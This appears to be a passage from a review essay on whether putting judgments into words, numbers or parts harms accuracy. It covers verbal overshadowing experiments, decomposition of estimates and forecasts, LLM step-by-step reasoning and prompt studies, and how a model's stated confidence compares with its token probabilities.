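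Training may matter more than the format. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) compares models trained to express uncertainty in words with one trained to predict a number. The number reflected the model's uncertainty slightly more faithfully, perhaps because the researchers could score it without first interpreting a phrase.

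## Whether putting a judgment into words makes it less accurate

People use percentages and phrases to report a judgment they have already made. Schooler's idea of verbal overshadowing is more worrying because it implies that putting something into words can damage the judgment itself. Most of the evidence comes from people who describe a face and then try to recognise it. Describing the face makes recognition worse, though sometimes by very little. It's much less clear that this finding applies to confidence questions.

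### Describing a robber

Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some participants then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated writing task. Everyone later looked at a line-up of eight photographs and either picked the robber or said he wasn't there. In the first experiment, 64% of the people who hadn't described the robber picked him out, compared with 39% of those who had described him.

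Later studies mostly found smaller effects, and a few found that describing a face helped. The published studies also contained more significant results than such small samples should have produced, which suggests that some studies that found no significant effect were never published. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories in *Registered replication report*. They used the original video and line-up, and each laboratory registered its plan in advance.

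The shared instructions mistakenly put the tasks in the wrong order. Participants spent five minutes describing the robber straight after the video, then did a crossword for 20 minutes before the line-up. In the first 1990 experiment, the 20-minute wait came before the description. One laboratory noticed the error before anyone had analysed the results, and 22 laboratories ran a second experiment in the original order.

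| Order after the video | Experiment | Picked the robber without describing him | Picked him after describing him | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe, wait, line-up | 1990 | 71% | 49% | −22 (−44 to −1) |
| Describe, wait, line-up | 2014, 31 laboratories | 55% | 51% | −4.0 (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| Wait, describe, line-up | 1990 | 64% | 39% | −25 |
| Wait, describe, line-up | 2014, 22 laboratories | 54% | 38% | −16.3 (−20.5 to −12.1) |

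When people described the robber just before the line-up, their recognition was worse in all 22 laboratories. When they described him straight after the video, the effect was too small for any single laboratory to establish and appeared only when the researchers pooled the results. The matching 1990 experiment found a large effect, but the estimate was very rough, with a confidence interval from less than one point to 44 points.

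Changing the order altered two delays at once. People who described the robber late had a fainter memory of him, and they also went straight from the description to the line-up. Alogna and colleagues point out that the police would need to know which delay matters. Witnesses seldom see a line-up immediately after giving a description, so police interviews will rarely do harm if the short gap is the cause. But witnesses often wait before describing a criminal, so interviews could do a lot of harm if the cause is a faded memory.

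Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart (2013), in *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!*, varied the two delays separately. They showed 509 children and adults a two-minute video of a man, then had them either describe his face or name four-legged animals. Some participants did everything in one session. Others waited a day before the description, or a day between the description and the line-up. Of those who described the man, 39% recognised him, compared with 63.9% of those who named animals, and neither delay made a detectable difference. But with about 85 people for each combination of task and delay, the experiment could easily have missed a difference as large as the 12 points between the two replications.

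### Worse recognition or more caution

Describing a face might make people more reluctant to pick anyone from a line-up without making them worse at recognising it, because trying to describe it could make them realise how little they remember. In both replications, among participants who failed to pick the robber, those who had described him were more likely to say he was absent and less likely to pick the wrong man. The robber was in every line-up, so saying he was absent was always a mistake, and extra caution would have looked like worse recognition.

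To separate the two, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes also tested people on innocent men in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*. In two of their experiments, each with nearly 1,200 students, participants saw a single photograph and said whether it showed the robber. About half were shown the robber's photograph, and the rest were shown an innocent man's.

The share of people who correctly identify the robber and the share who wrongly identify an innocent man can be combined into one measure of recognition and another of caution:

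d′ = z(correct identifications) − z(false identifications)

caution = −½ × [z(correct identifications) + z(false identifications)]

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling the robber from an innocent man, and a higher caution score means they are less willing to identify anyone. The last two columns below give d′ and the caution score, calculated from the results.

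| When people described the robber | Group | Identified the robber | Identified an innocent man | d′ | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video | Did not describe him | 65% | 29% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Straight after the video | Described him | 57% | 18% | 1.09 | 0.37 |
| Just before the photograph | Did not describe him | 68% | 25% | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Just before the photograph | Described him | 43% | 17% | 0.78 | 0.57 |

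People who described the robber straight after the video became more cautious but were no worse at recognising him. The small rise in their d′ may be chance. Those who described him just before seeing the photograph also became more cautious, but they got worse at recognising him too. Wilson and colleagues found the same pattern when they included people's confidence ratings in the analysis and when they used line-ups of six photographs. Describing someone just before the test therefore does harm recognition, although part of the drop in the original experiments probably came from caution.

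Describing the robber made people worse at recognizing him, but their stated confidence remained a good guide to whether they were right. In the line-up experiment with late descriptions, people who picked a suspect with high confidence were right 91% of the time if they had described the robber and 95% if they hadn't. In the experiment with single photographs, the figure was 87% for both groups. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the groups at any level of confidence.

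### Why a description might do harm

Schooler originally proposed that people who describe something then rely on their description instead of what they saw. If so, describing should be most harmful to those who can perceive more than they can say. Chin and Schooler (2008) report in *Why do words hurt?* on a wine experiment that supports this. Describing a wine made it harder to recognise for regular drinkers with no training. It made no difference to trained experts, who had the vocabulary, or to people who didn't drink wine, who had noticed little that they couldn't describe. The participants had chosen their own level of expertise, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But a later experiment in which people learned to recognise mushrooms had similar results. Those who had learned to tell mushrooms apart by eye did worse after describing one, while those who had learned facts about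 mushrooms seemed to do better.

Poor descriptions may also explain why describing late is worse. Wilson and colleagues found that people who waited 20 minutes before describing the robber used fewer words that would distinguish him from the other men in the line-up. A description such as "young, white, dark hair" fits all of them. To check this, the researchers gave 128 students who hadn't seen the video one description each and asked them to find the robber. Students picked him 14% of the time from early descriptions and 3% from late ones. Guessing would succeed about 12.5% of the time in a fair line-up of eight, so even the early descriptions were barely useful.

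Other findings fit this explanation less well. Many studies found that people who wrote better descriptions were no better at recognising the face. In one set of experiments, participants saw 13 faces and described only the last, but describing it made them worse at recognising the other 12 too.

Hatano, Ueno and colleagues (2015), in *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy*, used a computer simulation to argue that altered memories can explain these results after all. They trained a small neural network to recognise simple drawings of faces and to label their features, such as "drooping eyes" or "long nose". The same 20 middle units handled both images and labels. Putting a face into words made the network's internal representation of it less accurate. The network also reproduced the poorer recognition of faces that had not been described and the weak link between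 the quality of a description and recognition accuracy. The simulation shows that this explanation is possible, but not that human memory works this way.

The original research already suggested that the visual memory survives. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino describe an experiment from the 1990 paper that limited how long people had to recognise the face. The researchers reasoned that people consult their visual memory first and their description second, so hurrying them should reduce the harm, and it did. If the description had overwritten the visual memory, it would have impaired recognition however quickly people answered.

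Schooler later proposed that describing a face changes how people look at the next one. People normally recognise a face as a whole, but they describe it one feature at a time. After giving a description, they may keep examining separate features when they look at the line-up. This would explain why describing one face affects recognition of other faces, and why the effect often fades after a delay.

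The best support for this explanation comes from an experiment in which nobody described anything. After watching the robbery video, participants looked at large letters made up of smaller ones, such as an S made of tiny Js. Those who named the small letters were worse at picking out the robber than people who had spent the time reading, and those who named the large letters were better. But Chin and Schooler acknowledge that very little research has directly measured whether describing a face makes people focus on its parts. The results from Dehon and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with this explanation, because a day's wait after the description should have given people time to return to seeing faces as wholes.

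*Let's talk about faces* (Tyler, Towler and colleagues, 2022) offers weak evidence that describing faces may make people worse at matching them, even when the task doesn't rely on memory. Students judged whether two photographs, shown together, were of the same person. They then worked in pairs, each describing a face that the other couldn't see, and afterwards took another version of the first test. Their average AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.81. Since they didn't have to remember the faces, the drop could reflect a change in how they looked at them. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation, and the students may just have been tired after most of an hour of matching faces.

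The third explanation is that describing a face makes people more cautious about picking someone from a line-up. In support of this, Clare and Lewandowsky found in 2004 that describing a face improved accuracy when the culprit wasn't in the line-up, and made no difference when people had to pick someone. But other researchers have found harm even when people had to choose, and caution can't explain the loss of recognition that Wilson and colleagues measured after late descriptions.

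Chin and Schooler expect different explanations to hold in different situations, which seems right. Caution explains part of the effect, and may explain all of it when people describe a face soon after seeing it. When they describe it later, the evidence doesn't settle whether they rely on a poor description or look at faces differently.

### Listing reasons for a preference

People may also judge less well when they explain why they like something. In *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler asked 49 college students to rate brands of strawberry jam, and had some of them first analyse why they felt as they did about each jam. Those students' preferences agreed less with expert ratings from a consumer magazine than the other students' preferences did.

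A second, larger study, with 243 students, used college courses instead of jams. Some students analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. The evidence for the effect therefore doesn't come only from jams, but the same researchers ran both studies.

Agreement with experts is a questionable measure of accuracy for preferences. A robber is either in the line-up or not, but a student who likes a jam that the experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. Listing reasons might have made the students' preferences less conventional rather than worse. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that a change of attitude isn't harmful in itself and that the new attitude could be better informed, but they think people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked for reasons. If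 a reason against their preference comes to mind, people may change the preference to match it, even though that reason had little to do with what they originally liked.

Chin and Schooler describe another experiment with a firmer standard of accuracy. People judged how well pairs of stories matched. Some pairs had the same underlying structure, while others shared only surface details such as names and places. People who listed reasons for their judgments rated all the pairs as better matches and were worse at telling the two kinds apart.

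Putting thoughts into words hurts some kinds of thinking but not others. When people talked through their reasoning as they worked, they solved fewer insight problems, which need a sudden change of perspective, but did no worse on problems they could solve step by step. The effect may also depend on who is talking. In a study of reasoning problems, thinking aloud reduced accuracy among East Asian Americans but not among European Americans.

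### From descriptions to confidence numbers

These experiments compare people who described something or gave reasons with people who did neither, so none of them tests whether a confidence question makes judgment worse. In the robbery replications, every participant rated their confidence from 1 to 7 after choosing from the line-up, whether or not they had described the robber. The confidence question therefore couldn't have caused the difference between the two groups.

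Rating confidence is also a very different task from describing a face, which takes five minutes and produces a detailed record that the person can later mistake for the face. A rating takes a few seconds and contains nothing about what the robber looked like, so it has no obvious way to distort the memory of him. It also usually comes after the decision, whereas the harmful descriptions came before.

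Other parts of the analogy are more plausible. Someone who has to say how sure she is may look for reasons, and the ones she finds may not be what her judgment was based on. This resembles Double and Birney's view that a confidence question draws attention to irrelevant information. A confidence question could also make people more cautious, as describing a face does, and the experiments on perception already provide evidence of this.

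The wine experiment suggests a better test. If giving a number affects judgment the way giving a description does, confidence questions should do the most harm to people who judge well but aren't used to expressing their judgments as probabilities. An experimenter could compare experienced nurses who rarely use percentages with equally experienced nurses who use them every day, and ask half of each group to rate their confidence while judging which patients are getting worse. Without an experiment like this, the research on verbal overshadowing provides a reason to suspect, but not evidence, that giving numbers can harm judgment.

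### When step-by-step reasoning hurts models

Researchers can have a language model answer directly or write out its reasoning first, which gives them another way to test whether putting thoughts into words does harm. In *Mind Your Step*, Liu and colleagues (2024) chose tasks on which people do worse when they think in words, and tested whether the models of the time also did worse when they reasoned step by step.

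Putting a judgment into words made it less accurate on three kinds of task. The first was an artificial grammar task, in which the model sees strings of letters that follow hidden rules and decides whether new strings follow them too. People often pick up such patterns without being able to state the rules. The second was face recognition. The third was learning to sort items into categories when a simple rule works for most of them but a few are exceptions. Someone who reasons aloud tends to keep looking for a rule when memorising the exceptions would work better.

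The largest reported fall in accuracy was 36.3 percentage points, from GPT-4o answering directly to OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview attempting the same task. Because these are different models, the figure can't show how much of the fall came from reasoning. Comparisons of the same model with and without written reasoning are better evidence.

Liu and colleagues didn't expect models to share every human weakness. Verbal thinking can hurt people because their memory is limited. Someone comparing several flats, for example, will forget some details while talking about others, whereas a model can reread the whole list. On three further tasks where verbal thinking hurts people but the cause seemed unlikely to apply to models, step-by-step reasoning left the models' performance unchanged or improved it. Human results can therefore suggest where such reasoning might harm models, but only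 if the cause of the human problem also affects models.

Written reasoning can also help a lot when a task involves probabilities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which models chose between gambles. When the models answered directly, their choices were inconsistent and sometimes ignored the probabilities. When they reasoned step by step, they almost always chose the gamble with the highest expected value. Multiplying probabilities by prizes is easy to do in writing, unlike recognising a face.

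Reasoning can still make more recent models less accurate. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simple letter tasks, such as counting the characters in a word or deciding whether it reads the same backwards. Two of the models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-31B, have an optional thinking mode, so the researchers could test each with and without it.

With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen correctly judged whether a string was a palindrome for 95.2% of 800 strings without thinking (about 38 mistakes) and 88.6% with thinking (about 91 mistakes). Gemma performed almost equally well in both modes on the tasks where it was already close to perfect. The drop in Qwen's accuracy therefore can't be a general effect of reasoning about palindromes.

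A third model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, did better with thinking on several tasks, but the comparison is unreliable because the model could still reason in the "non-thinking" setting. That setting only prevented the test from recording the reasoning as a separate trace.

These results confirm that reasoning doesn't always help, but they don't repeat the 2024 test. Larni and colleagues chose their tasks because models process text in chunks and often can't access individual letters, not because talking through the tasks makes people worse at them. Checking for a palindrome letter by letter, for example, is a sensible method for a person. The models were also fairly small, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may perform differently. A proper repeat would give the grammar, face and category tasks to current models whose reasoning can be turned on and off, and compare each model's results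 in the two settings.

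## Whether splitting a judgment into parts makes it less accurate

Decomposition means splitting a question into parts beforehand, judging each part and combining the results, whereas a model reasoning step by step chooses its own steps. For example, someone could estimate how many tyres a city buys in a year by multiplying the number of cars by four and then by the share of tyres replaced each year. This requires more numbers than a single guess, so if producing numbers harms judgment, decomposition should make estimates less accurate. In experiments, it has helped people a great deal with quantities they could barely guess at, but it has made some easier estimates worse. It has improved language models' answers to questions with a clear logical structure, but not their forecasts.

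### How errors combine

When someone multiplies estimates, their errors multiply too. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes the errors easier to follow. A log error of 0.5 means that an estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. If *n* parts each have a log error of *s*, and the correlation between any two parts' errors is *r*, then

combined log error = s × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

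| Estimate | Log error | Typically wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Three parts at 0.5 each, independent errors | 0.87 | 2.4 |
| Three parts at 0.5 each, errors correlated at 0.5 | 1.22 | 3.4 |
| A poor direct guess | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| A good direct guess | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Splitting the question gives an estimate that is more accurate than the poor guess but less accurate than the good one, even though each part is easier to estimate than the whole. With three parts whose errors are independent, each part would need a log error below 0.35 for the combined estimate to be more accurate than the good guess.

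Errors are correlated when one mistake affects several parts. Someone who overestimates how rich a city is may overestimate both how many cars it has and how often drivers replace their tyres. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

Chains of probabilities are especially sensitive to small errors in the same direction. Suppose an event requires five steps, and each has a 90% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the event is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A forecaster who judges every step at 80% gets 0.8⁵, or 33%. Her mistake adds 0.07 to her expected Brier score, whereas saying 50% would have added less than 0.01. If her errors were random, so that she judged each step at 85% half the time and 95% half the time, her forecasts would still average 59%.

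*The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, a forum post reviewing the research, cites arguments by the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Gwern Branwen that multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps reliably gives too low an estimate. This would happen if people hesitate to give any step 98%, or if they judge later steps as though the earlier ones were still in doubt. For example, a start-up that has already won over investors and regulators is probably better than most, so it is more likely to find customers. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome.

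### Quantities people can barely guess

To test decomposition, MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a student newspaper in Oregon and randomly assigned them to estimate quantities either directly or by working through a set of parts. The table gives the typical error as a factor, so 2 means an estimate was twice or half the correct answer.

| Quantity (US unless stated) | Correct answer | Error factor, direct guess | Error factor, from parts |
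|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 |
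| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 |

MacGregor and Armstrong predicted that splitting a judgment would help with numbers that were both very large and unfamiliar. It helped with five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, although two of those gains, for shoes and trousers, could have been due to chance. The typical improvement was about fourfold, calculated by dividing one error factor by the other. MacGregor and Armstrong describe it as about twentyfold because they subtracted one factor from the other instead.

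The evidence of harm is thinner. MacGregor and Armstrong report that decomposition increased error by 458% for the four small quantities, but this figure is also based on subtraction, and division gives about 50%. Only the estimate of Argentine immigrants got significantly worse. The estimate for the coin got significantly better, and the three results other than immigrants roughly cancel out. Their reanalysis of an earlier study gives some further evidence of harm. For five smaller quantities on which people roughly agreed, such as the number of marriages, decomposition raised the typical error factor from 1.8 to 2.3. The factor fell from 99.3 to 3.0 for six very large and uncertain quantities.

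The immigration question shows how splitting can go wrong. People had to estimate the population of the United States, a far larger number than the answer, and were typically wrong by a factor of about two. Their estimates of each part also varied as much as other people's direct guesses, so splitting did not make the problem easier. Looking up the population would have removed one of the errors. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin gave participants that figure in their 1993 study of decomposition, and those participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole.

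Avoiding very large numbers is useful partly because they are hard to check by intuition. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, accidentally gave the number of cards people sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. Other papers repeated the figure, and nobody questioned it.

Splitting a question also lowered people's confidence. After estimating, participants gave the chance that their answer was within 10% of the truth. Those who guessed directly gave an average of 38.9%, and 10.9% of their answers were that close. Those who split the question gave an average of 32.6%, and 9.0% of their answers were that close. Splitting therefore reduced overconfidence from 28 to 23.6 percentage points, but only because it lowered their confidence. Confidence sometimes fell much more than accuracy did.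 On the question about the number of presidents, average confidence fell from 64% to 35%, although the estimates were almost as accurate as those from direct guessing.

### Splitting a probability

A forecaster can split a probability by considering how likely an event is if something else happens and how likely it is if it doesn't. For a football team whose best striker may be injured, the calculation is

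P(win) = P(fit) × P(win if fit) + P(not fit) × P(win if not fit)

Suppose a team's striker has a 50% chance of being fit, and the team has a 70% chance of winning with her and 30% without, so its overall chance is 50%. If a forecaster's three judgments are each typically wrong by ten points, at random, the combined estimate is typically wrong by about eight, slightly better than a direct guess that is typically wrong by ten. But if the team's chances are 90% with her and 10% without, the error rises to about 11 points, because a mistake about her fitness changes the estimate more.

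*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) uses a model of measurement error to derive a general expression for the random error in a decomposed judgment, based on the characteristics of the component judgments. The paper then uses this expression to work out how much decomposition changes the error compared with asking for the probability directly. The analysis concerns reliability, or how much a person's judgments vary by chance. Reliable judgments can still be inaccurate, for example if a person consistently underestimates every part.

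In two experiments reported in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) had graduate business students judge probabilities for 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or in parts, by way of a related event. The students answered the questionnaire more than once so that the researchers could measure consistency. The split judgments were both more consistent and more accurate. But when researchers in another experiment combined untrained forecasters' separate probabilities into forecasts of compound events, the results were no better calibrated than the forecasts people made directly.

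Few experiments have tested the chains of probabilities that forecasters often multiply together. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* quotes a 2006 review that found researchers had rarely compared decomposed forecasts with those of a control group. Several of the successes in that review came from tasks such as splitting a sales record into a trend and a seasonal pattern, which is very different from multiplying the chances of five events. According to the review, splitting can also reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when making so many judgments tires people out.

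A reader of the post points out that people who split a forecast will usually also think about it for longer, so any improvement might come entirely from the extra thought. The post proposes giving both methods the same 20 minutes and having about four people make 70 forecasts. Equal time would help, but the experiment would be too small. If people's Brier scores varied about as much as language models' do in forecasting tests, 35 forecasts per method would probably miss any difference smaller than 0.1.

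### When naming the parts raises the total

Splitting an event into parts can change its judged probability even when nobody learns anything new. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which reflects the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of a hypothesis H rather than its alternative A is

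P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Suppose someone estimates the chance that a person died of natural causes. If "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" has 4, the answer is 60%. If the question instead mentions "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes", the separate supports might be 4, 3 and 2, which add up to 9 and raise the answer to 9/13, or 69%. Naming the causes brings to mind cases that the broad phrase didn't, or makes the causes more vivid. Listing specific unnatural causes instead would have lowered the answer.

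The same thing happens to experts making practical decisions. In one experiment, 32 men experienced in planning searches assigned probabilities to the places a missing person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. A search leader who followed that estimate might move the team because of how the question was laid out.

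People might take a named cause as a hint that the researcher thinks it likely. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. People had no reason to take their own phone digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

When there are only two possibilities, the theory predicts that their judged probabilities will add up to 100%, because each description is the alternative to the other. The paired estimates from Friedman's national security officials added up to more than 100%, and unpacking doesn't explain the excess.

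In experiments reported in 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues found that naming parts can also lower the probability people give, if the named parts are unlikely. For example, people may give death from disease a lower probability if the question mentions "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease". The original theory doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that each extra example can only add support. Unlikely examples may draw attention away from the more likely ones people would have thought of themselves.

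The direction of the error therefore depends partly on how someone splits the question. The final figure tends to be too low if people underrate each step in a chain that must all happen, and too high if they overrate each item in a list of alternatives. For example, if an event could happen in five separate ways, each with a 5% chance, judging each at 8% gives a total of 40% instead of 25%. A belief distribution fixes the total at 100%, but filling one in usually made Hu and Simmons's participants more confident.

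### Forecasting prompts

Developers can tell a language model to split a forecast into parts by adding a sentence to the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 prompt additions on four models from 2024. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events after their training data ended, such as whether four SpaceX Starship launches would reach outer space in 2024. The control prompt asked only for a percentage. In a second experiment, they tested longer prompts on the same questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini.

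| Added instruction | Change in Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events happen | −0.011 |
| Decompose by time | −0.008 |
| Decompose the event | +0.007 |
| Make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from several factors) | +0.008 |
| Reason in Bayesian steps | +0.030 |
| Give odds conditional on related events (second experiment) | +0.023 |

Only the last two changes were statistically significant in the main analysis. The margins of error are about 0.011, so splitting up the event or the time period is unlikely to have improved the score by more than 0.02. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, so the Bayesian prompt made forecasts about a seventh worse.

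These results can't show whether asking for a number does harm, because every prompt, including the control, asked for one. They also can't separate a worse answer from a worse report of confidence, because the answer to a forecasting question is itself a probability.

The Bayesian prompt told models to begin with a prior probability and update it using specific information. In odds form, the rule is

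new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence

where a likelihood ratio of 2 means that the evidence is twice as likely if the event is going to happen. This multiplication is correct only if each ratio takes account of the evidence before it. Suppose a model begins at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and reads three news reports with a ratio of 2 each. It reaches odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If all three reports describe the same announcement, it should have counted the announcement once and stopped at 33%.

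Schoenegger and colleagues didn't test whether the models made this mistake. They suggest that the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without really reasoning about probabilities. The Bayesian prompt did produce the most extreme forecasts, averaging 19.9 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the control. But extremeness alone doesn't explain poor scores. Step-by-step reasoning and Fermi estimates both produced forecasts averaging 17.2 points from 50%, but step-by-step reasoning scored slightly better than the control and Fermi estimates scored slightly worse.

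In the conditional-odds prompt, experienced human forecasters asked the model for the odds of the event if each of two or three related statements were true. They didn't ask how likely the statements were, or what the odds would be if the statements were false. This made the decomposition incomplete, so the model had to estimate the overall probability instead of calculating it from the parts. The forecasters also asked for final odds and then for a number between 0 and 100, which may have confused the models.

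The models were also much weaker than current ones, and each produced the parts and the final forecast in a single reply. A better test would collect the parts separately, calculate the forecast from them outside the model, and give the control the same amount of computation.

### Compound answers

Splitting works much better when the parts and the rule for combining them are clear. In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) gave models questions with four options, exactly one of which was right. Each option joined two answers with "and", "or" or "neither/nor". For the question "What would you use to write on a whiteboard?", "a marker and a dry-erase pen" is right and "a marker and chalk" is wrong.

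Their method asks the model about each single answer, such as "chalk", and never shows it a compound option. The model chooses between a statement that the answer fits the question and a statement that it doesn't. The researchers rescale the token probabilities of the two choices to add up to one. A separate program then looks for the true and false labels that best match these probabilities while being logically consistent and leaving exactly one option right. The average question takes 5.6 calls to the model instead of one.

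On commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 48.3 out of 100 with the best direct prompt and 75.8 when the judgment was split into parts. The score is macro-F1, which here is almost the same as the percentage of right answers. The gain was largest for "neither/nor", where the score rose from 13.9, which is worse than guessing, to 75.1. The model had usable information about each answer but combined it badly.

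Most of the gain came from splitting rather than from the program's search. When the researchers simply multiplied the probabilities for each option, the score was already 72.2. This supports a 1975 suggestion by Armstrong and colleagues that people may be more accurate if they supply the judgments and a computer combines them.

Splitting options joined by "and" also lowered the score of Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, from 84.3 to 78.3 on commonsense questions and from 86.3 to 82.6 on reading comprehension. That model already handled "and" well, so splitting had less room to help, and a mistake about either part can make the whole answer wrong. For example, the smaller Llama model judged 83% of the single answers correctly on commonsense questions. If its errors were independent, it would judge both parts of an option correctly only 69% of the time.

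Junias and Pacheco also compared four ways of getting evidence about each part, including asking the model to rate each statement from 0 to 10.

| Evidence on each part | 8B model, commonsense | 8B model, reading | 70B model, commonsense | 70B model, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best direct prompt) | 48.3 | 47.6 | 59.5 | 61.9 |
| Token probabilities, choosing between opposite statements | 75.8 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
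| Token probability of "True", each statement separately | 73.9 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| Share of five sampled choices | 71.7 | 66.9 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Stated confidence, each statement separately | 53.5 | 48.0 | 72.4 | 78.6 |

With stated confidence, the smaller model lost nearly all the benefit of splitting. It scored 20 points lower than with the "True" probabilities on commonsense questions and 19 points lower on reading comprehension. This is the fairest comparison because both methods presented each statement separately. One possible reason for the gap is that when a model rates both a statement and its opposite 8 out of 10, the ratings don't help decide between them. For the larger model, the gap was only about six points on both sets of questions, and on reading comprehension its stated confidence was more useful than repeated sampling.

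## Whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal likelihoods

When Junias and Pacheco split questions into parts, a small model's token probabilities were far more useful than the confidence it stated, so the two measures carried different information. In small open models, the two agree only loosely from one question to the next, and the level of agreement depends on how researchers measure them. There is little evidence on whether they agree in the strongest models, because researchers have mostly compared those models' stated confidence with the facts rather than with their token probabilities.

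### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt listed lettered answer options, the probabilities the larger models gave to the letters closely matched how often those letters were right. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. It got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

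These were mostly base models. Developers turn a base model into a chatbot partly by training it on people's preferences between replies, and Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained this way looked badly calibrated. A simple correction fixed much of the miscalibration on several tests. It raises each option's probability to the same power and rescales the results to add up to one. With a power of 0.5, for example, a split of 95% to 5% becomes 81% to 19%. The correction keeps the options in the same order, so the training had mostly made the probabilities too extreme rather than changed their order.

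In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked chatbots to state their confidence as a number. They couldn't read the token probabilities of closed models such as GPT-4, so they sampled ten answers to each question and used the share matching the most common answer as the internal likelihood. The table gives the expected calibration error for two of their five models.

| Model and questions | Share of ten sampled answers | Stated confidence | Stated confidence, after four guesses |
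|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, school science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |
| Claude 1, trivia | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| Claude 1, school science | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 1, common misconceptions | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.372 |

GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated than its sampled answers on all three sets of questions, but Claude 1's was better only on trivia. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, helped both models on the two harder sets. Hu and Simmons found the reverse in people, who usually became more overconfident when they spread probability over several outcomes.

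Later comparisons reached different conclusions. Kim and Kang cite work from 2024 in which Ni and colleagues found token probabilities more reliable for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found agreement among sampled answers more reliable than stated confidence. All of this research compares how well the measures predict whether an answer is right. Two measures could predict correctness equally well and still differ on most individual answers.

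### Thirty models, question by question

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with internal likelihoods in the same 30 open models they used to test whether asking for confidence changes a model's answers. On the same eight multiple-choice tasks, they compared each confidence score, from 0 to 10, with the token probability of the option the model had chosen. On two other tasks with free-text answers, they used semantic entropy instead of token probability.

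They first averaged both measures over all the questions in each setting (a combination of task, model and prompt) and checked whether settings with higher token probabilities also had higher stated confidence. Then they checked whether, within each setting, the model stated more confidence on the questions where its token probability was higher.

| Comparison | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
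| Between settings | All | 0.48 |
| Between settings | Base | 0.26 |
| Between settings | Instruction-tuned | −0.005 |
| Between questions, averaged over settings | All | 0.135 |

Much of the 0.48 correlation could come from mixing two kinds of model. Suppose base models average a token probability of 60% and a stated confidence of 70%, while instruction-tuned models average 90% on both. The two measures would then correlate across all the models even if they were unrelated within each group. Instruction-tuned models did tend to score higher on both measures, and when Zhang and colleagues looked at those models alone, the correlation disappeared.

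For a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer, the relevant figure is the correlation across questions. It is 0.135, so stated confidence accounts for less than 2% of the variation in token probability. If a model gives one answer an 8 and another a 10, the second is only slightly more likely to have the higher token probability.

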